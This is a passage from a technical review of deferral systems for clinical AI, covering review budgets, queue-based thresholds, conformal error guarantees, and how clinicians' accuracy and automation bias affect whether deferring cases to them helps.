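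The alternative is to decide on each patient at arrival and adjust the threshold over time. If $\tau_t$ is the expected saving that a case must exceed to qualify for review, the clinic can update it after each day:

$$\tau_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \tau_t + \eta\,(D_t - B_t)\big)$$

The threshold rises after a day with too many deferrals and falls after a day with few, at a speed set by η. This corrects for gradual changes, such as a rise in the average risk of patients, but only after the first overruns. It also means that similar patients can be deferred on one day and not on another, which a hospital may find hard to explain.

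Moving the threshold works poorly when many patients have the same score. In the running example with cost-sensitive labels, every patient in group B has an expected saving of 0.42. A threshold of 0.41 sends all 250 to a clinician, and a threshold of 0.43 sends none. A clinic that wants 100 reviews would have to pick patients from the group at random or keep a hard cap as well.

### Penalties during training

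Developers can also build the budget into the deferral rule. The obvious method is to add a penalty for missing the target coverage, but the right penalty weight is hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on a set of ordinary photographs with a target coverage of 20%. Coverage was 0% with a weight of 1 and 100% with a weight of 50, and none of the weights they tried in between met the target.

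Zhan used an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty during training. If $\bar d$ is the average deferral probability and ρ the target, training minimizes

$$\text{expected cost} + \lambda\,(\bar d - \rho) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\max(\bar d - \rho,\, 0)^2$$

together with the penalties that spread work among the graders. The multiplier λ acts as a price on deferral. After each pass through the training data, it rises if the average is above the target and falls if it is below, but it never becomes negative. The squared term, weighted by μ, applies only above the target. The update has the same form as the moving threshold, except that it stops when training ends.

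Zhan tested six targets and trained the router ten times for each. The table shows the averages.

| Target | Actual deferral rate | Unused (points) | Clinical cost per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.1% | 4.9 | 0.162 | 89.7% |
| 30% | 23.6% | 6.4 | 0.139 | 91.3% |
| 40% | 34.2% | 5.8 | 0.098 | 94.2% |
| 50% | 41.7% | 8.3 | 0.097 | 94.3% |
| 60% | 45.9% | 14.1 | 0.091 | 94.7% |
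| 70% | 47.7% | 22.3 | 0.091 | 94.7% |
| None | 50.3% | | 0.092 | 94.6% |

The average rate stayed below every target. Zhan regards this as clinically preferable to deferring too much, but leaving reviews unused was a drawback at the lower targets. With a target of 25%, about a fifth of the available reviews went unused, and the clinical cost was 0.162, compared with 0.098 at a target of 40%. Most of this shortfall came from converting deferral probabilities to yes-or-no decisions. The average probability was 23.9%, 1.1 points below the target, and the conversion lowered the rate by another 3.8 points.

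A hospital with graders for 25% of its images would therefore do better to train with a target of 30%. The actual deferral rate would be 23.6%, and the clinical cost would fall from 0.162 to 0.139. That rate is only 1.4 points below the hospital's capacity, which equals the standard deviation between training runs, so the hospital should check the rate of the router it plans to install. Targets above 50% have little effect, because a router with no budget defers only about half the images.

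The experiment shows that this method can control an average over a mixed test set. Zhan did not report results for each collection, so a router that met its target overall may still have exceeded it on ORIGA. The method also requires retraining whenever the number of reviewers changes.

Nguyen and colleagues instead set upper and lower limits on each expert's share of the work within each training step. This avoids the search for a penalty weight, but dividing the work evenly reduced accuracy slightly, from 97.4% to 96.4% on the tissue images with three experts. One of those experts was 99% accurate, and the system sent that expert 46% of all images when it chose freely. They consider the even split preferable in practice, partly because an overworked expert might not stay 99% accurate.

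### Queues and delay

Cases above the daily budget can also wait for a later slot. A queue absorbs short surges, but it remains stable only if average deferrals are below average capacity. With 20 slots and an average of 22 deferrals a day, the backlog reaches about 500 cases after 250 working days. A backlog builds even when deferrals average exactly 20, because unused slots on quiet days can't be saved for busy ones. Random variation alone then produces an expected backlog of about 50 cases after 250 days, or two and a half days of work.

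Having enough reviewers overall does not ensure that reviews happen in time. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied social media platforms, where a review is useful only while people are still viewing a post. In one of their examples, there are enough reviewers in total, but all the posts arrive early and all the reviewers come later, so no post is reviewed while people are still viewing it. Similarly, a sepsis alert deferred at midnight could be reviewed too late if clinicians review deferred cases at nine in the morning.

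Their admission rule compares the benefit of a review with the length of the queue. For a post of type *k*, let $r_k$ be the expected harm per period of leaving the automatic decision alone, $\ell_k$ the number of periods for which the post matters, and $Q_k$ the number of posts of that type already waiting. The system sends the post for review if

$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k$$

where β sets how much harm justifies a longer queue. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks from the type with the most waiting posts, after adjusting for how quickly reviewers handle each type.

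Lykouris and Weng simulated 500,000 periods in which staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two. They measured each policy's loss beyond that of a benchmark with the same review capacity. For their rule, this extra loss stayed close to zero for all post lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods. For policies that did not use the state of the queue, it generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. One of those policies was given the arrival rates and the number of reviewers in every period, so that information did not make up for leaving out the actual queue.

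A queue with priorities can leave some cases unreviewed. In a second simulation, one type of post was harmful 95% of the time, but the system did not know this at the start. Another type mattered for longer and always had the longer queue. Under a simpler learning rule, reviewers never saw a post of the harmful type, so the system never learned to remove them. Lykouris and Weng solved this by moving posts of an uncertain type to the front, one at a time. A clinic would similarly need to reserve some reviews for rare conditions. It would also have to rank waiting patients by urgency, which queue length does not measure.

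*To Defer or Not to Defer?* derives the best threshold when each waiting case has a cost. In its simulations, a wrong automatic answer costs 1, a deferral costs 0.25, and each case in the queue costs 0.03 per round. In each round, one new case arrives and the expert finishes a waiting case with probability 0.35. If waiting were free, the system should defer whenever the model's probability of being right is below 75%. With *b* cases already waiting, that threshold is at most

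$$1 - 0.25 - 0.03 \times \frac{b + 0.65}{0.35}$$

The last term is the cost of the added waiting if nobody defers another case afterwards. The threshold is at most 69% with an empty queue, 35% with four cases waiting and 9% with seven. When the queue reaches its limit of eight cases, the system cannot defer any more. The rule protects the expert's time by accepting automatic answers that are probably wrong, so a clinic that uses such a rule should report how often this happens.

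The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. On medical exam questions, agreement among a language model's repeated answers was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all its answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated the rate of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best learning method. Learning the true probabilities also requires reviews, because only an expert's check shows whether an answer was right.

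Neither study used real clinicians or patients, and both assume that reviewers are always right. They support the principle that a deferral threshold should change with the queue, but a hospital would need its own estimates of how quickly a delayed review loses its value.

### When a risk limit and a budget conflict

All of these controls ration a fixed number of reviews, which is sometimes too small for the level of safety the hospital has promised. Strict error targets can require many reviews. On 15 datasets from medicine and other fields, Singh and colleagues set a target of 90% set coverage for each class. The system deferred 38.3% of cases on average, and a more cautious version deferred 71.9%. The reported average costs, 0.143 and 0.021 per case, are lower than the cost of the reviews alone at 0.5 each, so they must have been calculated with reviews costing almost nothing.

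In the running example, suppose the hospital promises a cost-weighted selective risk of at most 0.25 and has 100 review slots for 1,000 patients. The best use of the slots is to review 100 patients from group B. The remaining 900 patients then have a total expected cost of

$$120 + 150 \times 0.92 + 100 \times 0.60 + 50 \times 0.32 = 334$$

or 0.37 each, which is above the limit. No choice of thresholds can do better with 100 reviews. Meeting the limit takes 274, so the hospital cannot keep both promises by adjusting the software.

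Hiring more reviewers is the direct solution, and in this example it would be worthwhile. The extra 174 reviews would lower the total clinical cost from 384 to about 319, even with each review counted at 0.5.

Postponing review helps only if the shortage is temporary. If every 1,000 patients leave 174 cases unreviewed, the backlog keeps growing. Delay also makes review less useful. If each day of waiting reduces the saving from review by 0.05, the saving of 0.42 for a patient in group B is gone after about eight days, and the saving of 0.10 for a patient in group C is gone after two.

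The hospital could instead use the model for fewer patients. With the same mix of risks, 100 review slots are enough for about 365 patients. The other 635 still need care, so this works only if someone other than the reviewers can provide it. Excluding a site where the model performs badly saves more reviews per excluded patient. Without the ORIGA images, for example, the glaucoma router's deferral rate would fall from 43.7% to 35.7%.

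If none of these options is available, the hospital should not deploy the model under that risk limit. It could accept a limit of 0.37 instead, which might still be safer than its current care. Clinicians and managers should make that decision openly, because lowering the deferral rate to fit the budget would raise the risk to the same level without anyone having agreed to it.

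## Can a system guarantee its error rate before it is used?

A developer can guarantee an error rate in advance, but only on average or with a stated probability, and only if future patients resemble those in a labeled calibration sample that was not used to train the model. The developer uses this sample to set thresholds, not to correct probabilities. The guarantee therefore holds even for a poor model, which must defer more patients to meet it.

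### Bounding the error rate from a sample

Suppose a calibration sample of 1,000 patients has the same mix as the running example. With labels fixed at a cutoff of 0.5 and a confidence threshold of 0.65, the model retains 900 patients and makes 42 errors, a selective risk of 4.7%. The true rate could be higher, because another sample might have contained more errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the exact binomial upper bound, the value *b* that solves

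$$\sum_{j=0}^{42}\binom{900}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{900-j} = \delta$$

With δ = 0.05, the bound is 6.0%. If the true error rate were 6.0%, only 5% of samples would contain 42 errors or fewer.

Their algorithm sorts the sample by confidence and searches for the lowest threshold whose bound is under the target. It tests a threshold in the middle, then tries a lower one, which gives higher coverage, if the first passes, or a higher one if it fails. Each test is another chance for a threshold to pass by luck, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of tests. A search through 1,000 patients takes 10 tests, which leaves δ = 0.005 for each and raises the bound from 6.0% to 6.8%. A hospital with a target of 6.5% could accept the threshold if it had planned only that one test, but not after the search.

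Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on small everyday photographs with about 5,000 calibration images and δ = 0.001. With a target error rate of 2%, the system retained 84.7% of new images and misclassified 1.5% of those it retained. The error rate on new images stayed below the bound at all six targets.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, found a way to avoid dividing δ. The developer fixes the order of the thresholds before looking at the sample, tests them one by one and stops at the first failure. In the running example, a natural order starts with group A alone and then adds B, D and C. The bounds for these four steps are 2.0%, 4.2%, 6.0% and 9.8%. With a target of 6.5%, the first three steps pass, so the model can retain 900 patients. The method also works for rules with two thresholds and for several error rates at once.

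### Why a bound on misses is looser

The two-threshold rule from the running example retains groups A and D, 650 patients in all. The table gives a separate 95% upper bound for each of four error rates, assuming the developer fixed the thresholds beforehand.

| Error rate | Errors / patients | Observed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retained patients | 22 / 650 | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| Healthy patients labelled diseased | 16 / 610 | 2.6% | 4.0% |
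| Diseased patients labelled healthy | 6 / 40 | 15% | 27% |
| "Healthy" labels that are wrong | 6 / 600 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The bound on the miss rate is loose because only 40 of the retained patients have the disease. Even with no misses, the sample would need 29 retained patients with the disease to show that the miss rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. The same six misses give a much tighter bound on how often a "healthy" result is wrong, because 600 patients received that result. That bound is 2.0%, below the 2.5% limit for calling a group healthy under the example's costs.

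A hospital may want to limit both the miss rate and the false alarm rate among retained patients. Rava and Gang (2026) point out in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* that neither a low overall selective risk nor reliable labels guarantee both limits, because a class with few retained patients barely affects the total. They test pairs of thresholds and combine all the pairs that pass into one rule, which meets both limits with a chosen probability. A single calculation covers the whole search, so trying more pairs doesn't weaken the bound. In data on criminal reoffending, a classifier that had to label everyone kept one error rate near its 25% target but not the other. With abstention, both rates were typically below 25%. The method needs enough retained cases from each class.

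### Conformal prediction, step by step

In its simplest form, conformal prediction builds each patient's set of labels in three steps:

1. For each calibration patient, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means the model was surprised.
2. Sort the *n* scores and take the one in place ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the tolerated error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
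3. For a new patient, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new patient comes from the same population, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. A deferral system can act when the set has one label and send the patient to a clinician when it is empty or has both.

In the running example with α = 0.1, the threshold is the 901st of 1,000 scores, which is 0.40. Every patient then gets a single label, the same one as with a cutoff of 0.5, and nobody goes to review. Set coverage is 91.8%, so the 90% guarantee holds. But the sets contain the true label for only 34 of the 100 diseased patients, because the 900 healthy patients largely determine the threshold.

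Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, calculate the minimum coverage that an overall guarantee ensures for the rarer class. If a share π of patients is diseased and the guarantee allows an overall error rate of α, coverage among diseased patients could be as low as 1 − α/π. In their lung cancer data, 22.8% of patients had the outcome of interest, so a 90% overall guarantee ensures only 56% coverage for those patients. With 10% diseased, as in the running example, the minimum is 0%.

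Class-conditional, or Mondrian, conformal prediction fixes this problem by calculating a separate threshold for each label, using only calibration patients who truly have that label. In the example, the threshold becomes 0.92 for "diseased" and 0.08 for "healthy". Group A gets the label "healthy", groups C and D get "diseased", and group B gets both labels and goes to a clinician.

| Thresholds | Target | Set coverage, diseased | Set coverage, healthy | Patients deferred | Clinical cost |
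|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for both labels | 90% | 34% | 98.2% | 0 | 1,336 |
| One per label | 90% | 94% | 91.6% | 250 | 321 |
| One per label | 95% | 100% | 98.2% | 950 | 491 |

With a 90% target, separate thresholds come close to the lowest possible cost of 311, but only by coincidence, because the method does not take costs into account. Raising the target to 95% defers all but 50 patients and pushes the cost above 426, the cost of a well-placed cutoff with no review.

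Set coverage also differs from accuracy on retained cases. Suppose that of 100 diseased patients, 85 get both labels, 5 get "diseased" and 10 get "healthy". Set coverage is 90%, but the model misses the disease in 10 of the 15 patients it does not defer. The per-class guarantee instead limits wrong automatic "healthy" results as a share of all diseased patients, including those deferred. That share is 10% in this example.

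### Guaranteeing an average cost

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from wrong labels to other losses. Let λ control how cautious the system is and $\hat R(\lambda)$ be its average loss on the *n* calibration patients. If no patient's loss can exceed *B*, the method picks the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

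The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the next patient. Suppose the loss is 20 for each diseased patient who gets an automatic "healthy" result and 0 for everyone else. When clinicians review groups B and C, six misses give an average loss of 0.12, and the left side is 0.14. The hospital can therefore guarantee an average loss from missed disease of at most 0.14 per patient. With only 100 calibration patients, the second term alone would be 0.198, so the method could meet that target only by deferring everyone, even if the sample contained no misses.

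The proof requires that greater caution never increases any patient's loss. This holds for the loss above, but selective risk can rise when the system defers a patient it would have labelled correctly. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a weaker guarantee for that case. If *K* is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one case is left out, accuracy on retained cases is at least

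$$1 - \alpha - \frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

With 1,000 patients, a 5% target and an average *K* of 5, the guaranteed accuracy falls from 95% to about 94%. Developers would usually have to estimate the average *K* by resampling, which makes the guarantee approximate.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) also handles graded losses among the cases a system acts on. In one example, a model drafts radiology reports, and the hospital uses a draft only if its expected error is low enough.

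### Averages, groups and single patients

Conformal guarantees average over both patients and the calibration samples that the developer might have drawn. *Conformal Risk Control* reports a test on images of bowel polyps, where the aim was to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. A binomial bound avoids averaging over calibration samples by allowing failure in at most a stated share of them.

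The variation depends on the size of the sample. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the distribution of set coverage across samples, provided that no two patients have the same score. If *m* is the place of the threshold in the sorted list, set coverage follows

$$\text{Beta}(m,\; n-m+1)$$

For a 90% target, one calibration sample in 20 will give set coverage below 88% if it has 1,000 patients, below 85% if it has 100 and below 78% if it has 20. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. With separate thresholds, however, coverage for diseased patients depends on how many of them are in the sample, and at a prevalence of 10% it takes about 10,000 patients to find 1,000 with the disease.

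No method can turn these averages into a useful guarantee for each patient without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that, for numerical predictions, a method whose guarantee held for each patient in every population would have to give ranges of infinite average length.

Guarantees for groups of patients are possible. Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective omniprediction and fair abstention*, give an algorithm that abstains optimally within each of a set of groups chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap, as women and people over 60 do. For two-label problems, it can also guarantee a specified coverage in each group. Guarantees for small groups still require many labeled patients. If a group makes up 5% of patients and 10% of its members are diseased, a sample needs about 3,800 patients to include 19 diseased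 members of the group.

### A benchmark on 15 datasets

Singh and colleagues compared one overall threshold with separate thresholds in 3,150 runs, using 15 datasets, seven types of model, three probability adjustments and ten random seeds. Three of the datasets were medical, covering hospital readmission, breast lesions and thyroid disease. The team set a coverage target of 90% and assumed costs of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. The last column adds 0.5 to the reported cost for each deferred case.

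| Method | Set coverage, rare class | Abstention rate | Reported cost | With reviews at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-sensitive cutoff, no review | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| One conformal threshold | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 | 0.476 |
| One threshold per class | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.335 |
| Cost-controlled version | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.381 |

The result on set coverage is convincing because it agrees with the theory and appeared with all seven types of model. On truck component failures, where 1.7% of cases were positive, set coverage of the rare class rose from 0.8% to 89.8% with gradient-boosted models, but the number of deferrals tripled. The cost-controlled version gained a little more set coverage, largely by giving most cases both labels.

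The result on cost is much weaker. Singh and colleagues report that when each review costs 0.5, the cost-controlled version costs 0.313 per case, 39% less than the cutoff. But deferring 71.9% of cases would cost 0.36 per case before counting any errors, so the 0.313 must come from a lower abstention rate, which they do not state, or from a different calculation. They also give the cutoff's cost as 0.340 in one place and 0.510 in another, although the cutoff involves no reviews and its cost should not depend on their price.

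The reported costs in the table seem to exclude reviews. If they do, the last column gives the full costs, separate thresholds save almost nothing compared with the cutoff, and the cost-controlled version costs more. If the correct cost for the cutoff is 0.510, both versions cost less. The benchmark therefore shows that separate thresholds protect the rare class, but not that the extra reviews are worth their cost.

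Singh and colleagues also report that deferral can be worthwhile at review costs of up to 4.35 when a miss costs 50. A review at 4.35 costs far more than a false alarm, so it can only appear worthwhile when compared with a badly placed cutoff.

### Limiting errors among patients acted on

Per-class set coverage limits how many diseased patients the system misses, but a clinician about to act on a diagnosis needs to know how often such diagnoses are wrong. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* presents StratCP, which gives one guarantee for patients whose diagnosis the system accepts and another for those it defers.

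For accepted patients, StratCP limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong. It builds on *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), which compares each new patient with calibration patients who do not have the diagnosis. Suppose 4 of 1,000 calibration patients lack the diagnosis but score at or above a proposed cutoff. With 1 added to both counts for caution, the expected number of wrong diagnoses among 200 new patients is 200 × 5/1,001, or about 1. If 20 of them reach the cutoff, about 5% of those diagnoses should be wrong, which just meets a 5% limit.

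The remaining patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a guarantee of set coverage for all patients may not hold for them. If set coverage is 95% overall and 99% among the 80% of patients whom the system accepts, it is 79% among the rest. StratCP therefore calculates the second threshold using only calibration patients whom the same rule would have deferred.

The developers tested StratCP with existing models for retinal photographs and brain tumor slides, with a 5% limit on wrong diagnoses:

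| Task | Method | Patients selected | Selected patients wrongly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, 39 classes | StratCP | 119.2 | 4.8% |
| | Standard conformal prediction | 97.5 | 4.0% |
| Brain tumor with an IDH mutation | StratCP | | 4.6% |
| | Standard conformal prediction | | 9.6% |
| Survival of 18 months or more | StratCP | 36.6 | 4.6% |
| | Most likely label | | 22.3% |

In the eye task, both methods met the limit, and StratCP accepted 22% more patients. In the mutation task, standard conformal prediction exceeded the limit because its guarantee covers all patients rather than those selected. In the survival task, standard conformal prediction selected only 2.1 patients. A companion paper on electronic health records, also called *Act or Defer*, reports the largest gains for rarer classes.

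Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* that diagnosing one common type of brain tumor from slides alone would save $1,650 and 8.7 days of laboratory time per case, or $12.5 million a year in the United States. The annual total implies about 7,600 patients. If the error rate reached the 5% limit, about 380 of them would receive a wrong diagnosis, and the resulting harm would offset some of the savings. Prospective trials have not yet been done.

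A limit on false discoveries can also be a poor match for the costs of different errors. With the running example's costs, a 5% limit would be too loose for "healthy" labels and stricter than necessary for "diseased" ones. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* suggests applying the limit to patients whom a model filters out as low-risk, since these are the patients whose disease could be missed.

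### What breaks the guarantees

A guaranteed error rate may not hold for a different group of patients. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested four conformal methods on pancreatic cancers from such a group. The prediction sets were meant to include the correct subtype in 95% of cases, but the best method achieved only 85.3%, and correcting for differences between the groups did not close the gap.

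If only prevalence changes, per-class guarantees, including the one by Rava and Gang, still hold, but guarantees on overall selective risk or on the reliability of a label do not. Suppose the disease in the running example became twice as common but looked the same in those who had it. The model would still give an automatic "healthy" result to 6% of diseased patients in group A, but the share of "healthy" labels in that group that were wrong would rise from 1.0% to 2.2%.

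**Reused data.** If a developer tries 20 unsafe thresholds, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Li and colleagues avoided a less obvious kind of reuse by using separate patients to adjust the model to a new prevalence, set the thresholds and check the result. All three tasks required patients with known outcomes, but checking the system on patients who had already shaped it would have made its performance look too good.

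If the calibration sample has fewer than 9 diseased patients, a 90% per-class target puts "diseased" in every prediction set, so no patient can get an automatic "healthy" result. The minimum rises to 19 for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target. With fewer, the guarantee still holds, but only because clinicians review nearly everyone the model would have called healthy. In the lung cancer data, using one threshold for all patients reduced reviews partly by clearing patients who went on to have the outcome. Using a separate threshold for each class cleared fewer of these patients but sent nearly all patients to review. *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* reports the same problem outside medicine. With about 20 calibration compounds per test, the method fell back on a conservative default in 74% of tests.

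### Guarantees do not limit workload

A system can meet any of these risk targets by deferring every patient. Singh and colleagues suggest raising α until deferrals fit the available review capacity, which leaves a weaker guarantee. In the running example, a clinic with 100 review slots cannot handle the 250 patients deferred at a 90% target. Because all of group B has the same score, deferrals stay at 250 until the clinic lowers the target to 73%, when they drop to zero. The model then misses 26 diseased patients instead of 6, and the clinical cost rises from 321 to 596. Reviewing the 100 patients with the highest expected saving would give a clinical cost of 384.

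*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) jointly bounds selective risk and coverage. The coverage bound also limits the average deferral rate, but not the number of deferrals on a given day. Its tests used everyday photographs.

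## What happens to the cases that clinicians receive?

A risk guarantee covers only the cases that a model retains. The safety of the deferred cases depends on the clinicians who decide them, but most calculations so far have assumed that these clinicians are always right. In practice they make mistakes, and learning that the model has abstained may change which ones.

### How good the reviewer has to be

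Suppose a clinic defers a set *S* of its *N* patients. The automatic decisions on everyone else stay the same, so overall accuracy can change only through *S*. If the reviewer is right about a share *a* of those patients and the model would have been right about a share *b*, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{|S|}{N}\,(a-b)$$

Deferral therefore raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the deferred patients. Yu and colleagues proved this for their river study and calculated a break-even accuracy of 93% for one set of deferred days. When they varied the reviewer's accuracy, deferral made the final decisions less accurate at 90% and began to help somewhere between 90% and 95%.

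The cost version needs two error rates, because the reviewer's misses and false alarms have different costs. Let μ be the share of diseased patients whom the reviewer misses and φ the share of healthy patients whom the reviewer labels diseased. A review is worthwhile if its full expected cost is below that of the cheaper automatic label:

$$c + C_{FN}\,p\,\mu + C_{FP}\,(1-p)\,\varphi \;<\; \min\big(C_{FN}\,p,\; C_{FP}\,(1-p)\big)$$

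In group B of the running example, the cheaper label is "diseased", at 0.92 per patient, so the condition is

$$0.5 + 1.6\,\mu + 0.92\,\varphi < 0.92$$

Even a reviewer with no false alarms must miss fewer than 0.42/1.6, or about 26%, of the diseased patients. If the reviewer labels 10% of healthy patients as diseased, the limit on misses falls to about 21%.

The next table gives the break-even points for the three groups with the highest risk. The accuracy figures are for a reviewer who is assumed to err equally often on ill and healthy patients.

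| Group | Reviewer accuracy needed to beat the model's accuracy (cutoff 0.5) | Reviewer accuracy needed to lower cost, labels fixed at cutoff 0.5 | Reviewer accuracy needed to lower cost, model can relabel | Highest miss rate with no false alarms, model can relabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 92% | 56% | 83% | 26% |
| C | 60% | 13% | 99% | 1.25% |
| D | 68% | review never pays | review never pays | review never pays |

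The more accurate option can have the higher total cost. In group C, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time is far more accurate than the model, but a review has a total cost of 1.36, compared with 0.60 for labeling the patient diseased. In group B, the same reviewer is slightly less accurate than a model that labels everyone healthy, but a review has a total cost of 0.75, compared with 0.92 for the lowest-cost automatic label.

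With this reviewer, the total cost is 460 if both groups are sent to review, 426 if a cost-sensitive cutoff is used with no review, and 384 if only group B is sent. A hospital that planned its deferrals for a perfect reviewer would therefore lose money and worsen patients' health if its reviewer were only fairly good. For a team of reviewers, the same comparison is needed for each member, which the assignment methods described earlier try to estimate.

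### Why average scores do not settle the matter

Clinicians are not always more accurate than the AI. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors ordering tests and debating a diagnosis. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the scores from the accompanying paper in *Science*. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

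The physicians were generalists and internists, but specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. The test was also a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. The scores still rule out the assumption that every doctor will improve on every model.

Average accuracy doesn't show who should decide the deferred cases, because whether deferral helps depends on how much the AI's errors overlap with the physicians'. Suppose the AI is right about 80 of 100 emergency cases, physicians are right about 47, and the system defers 20. Given their average, the physicians could be right about all 20 or none of them. If the 20 are exactly the AI's errors, every correct answer from a physician is a gain. If the AI would have been right about 12 of the 20, physicians who scored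 their usual 47% on them would lower accuracy.

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer can still do worse than the AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4, an older language model, and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%.

### When clinicians know that the AI has abstained

Most evaluations of deferral combine a model's predictions with decisions that clinicians made without the system. This assumes that clinicians decide a deferred case exactly as they would without the AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

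The clinicians read written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous difficulty in breathing. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. The treatments for these conditions were, respectively, antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine the true causes.

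Each clinician decided nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians were randomly assigned to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to see a version that sometimes abstained. Three of these six cases included at least one prediction that the model usually got wrong. The abstaining version replaced each of those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you", but still showed the predictions for the patient's other conditions.

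The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of 135 predictions (three for each patient), and about 11% of those withheld were correct, which they allowed in order to imitate an imperfect system. This design separates clinicians' reactions from the quality of the deferral rule, but no real rule could pick out errors so well. A hospital's system would withhold uncertain predictions, many of which would be correct.

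The main results cover only these 28 predictions. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% (47–75) | 31% (22–42) | 40% (18–67) |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% (36–65) | 41% (31–53) | 55% (28–79) |
| AI abstained | 55% (40–69) | 42% (31–53) | 41% (19–68) |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. Abstention recovered 5 of those points, and the remaining 7-point loss was not statistically significant. With abstention, unneeded treatments returned to their level without AI, but missed treatments stayed 11 points above theirs, a significant difference.

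Whether abstention helped therefore depends on the alternative. It reduced overtreatment by 14 points compared with showing the wrong predictions, and left undertreatment almost unchanged. Compared with having no AI on these decisions, it increased undertreatment with no offsetting benefit. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure. The correct predictions may have helped on other decisions, so the results for this subset do not show whether the whole system was worth having.

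They suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in that group had to confirm that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still displayed may have drawn attention to the other conditions, because people tend to judge what comes easily to mind as more likely. Only the first explanation would apply to a system for a single disease, like the one in the running example. An earlier conservation study by Bondi and colleagues, in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, found that deferral reduced the harm from inaccurate AI.

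Previous experience with AI tools seemed to matter. When the AI abstained, missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used an AI tool in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The experienced group was also older and had higher proportions of men and physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally. The difference is a reason to try training, but it doesn't prove that training would work. Among physicians, missed treatments rose by 11 points, about as much as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

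Written cases only partly reproduce work on a ward. The survey took about 20 minutes and no patient was at risk, and clinicians might rely on AI differently under real pressure. They also had little time to get used to the tool. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste could explain part of the rise in missed treatments, which was about equal in both AI groups.

### The effect on earlier estimates

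A shift of this size can reverse the result of an evaluation. Suppose a reviewer in the running example would diagnose everyone correctly without AI, but misses 11% of diseased patients after learning that the model has abstained. Groups B and C contain 60 diseased patients, so the reviewer misses 6.6, at a cost of 132. The total cost rises from 311 to 443, which is more than the 426 for the cutoff with no review. If the miss rate rose by 2 percentage points, as it did among clinicians who had used AI before, the total would be 335 and review would still be worthwhile.

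The 11 points come from one survey about one condition, and nobody knows how well they apply elsewhere. But the calculation shows that the margin for error is small, because the benefit of reviewing groups B and C disappears once the reviewer misses 9.6% of the diseased patients in them. An evaluation that uses old decisions should therefore report how high the reviewers' miss rate could rise before the system stopped lowering clinical cost. The deferral rule can stay the same, but its error rates have to come from clinicians who know they are working with an abstaining system.

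### Breast screening: two simulations and a trial

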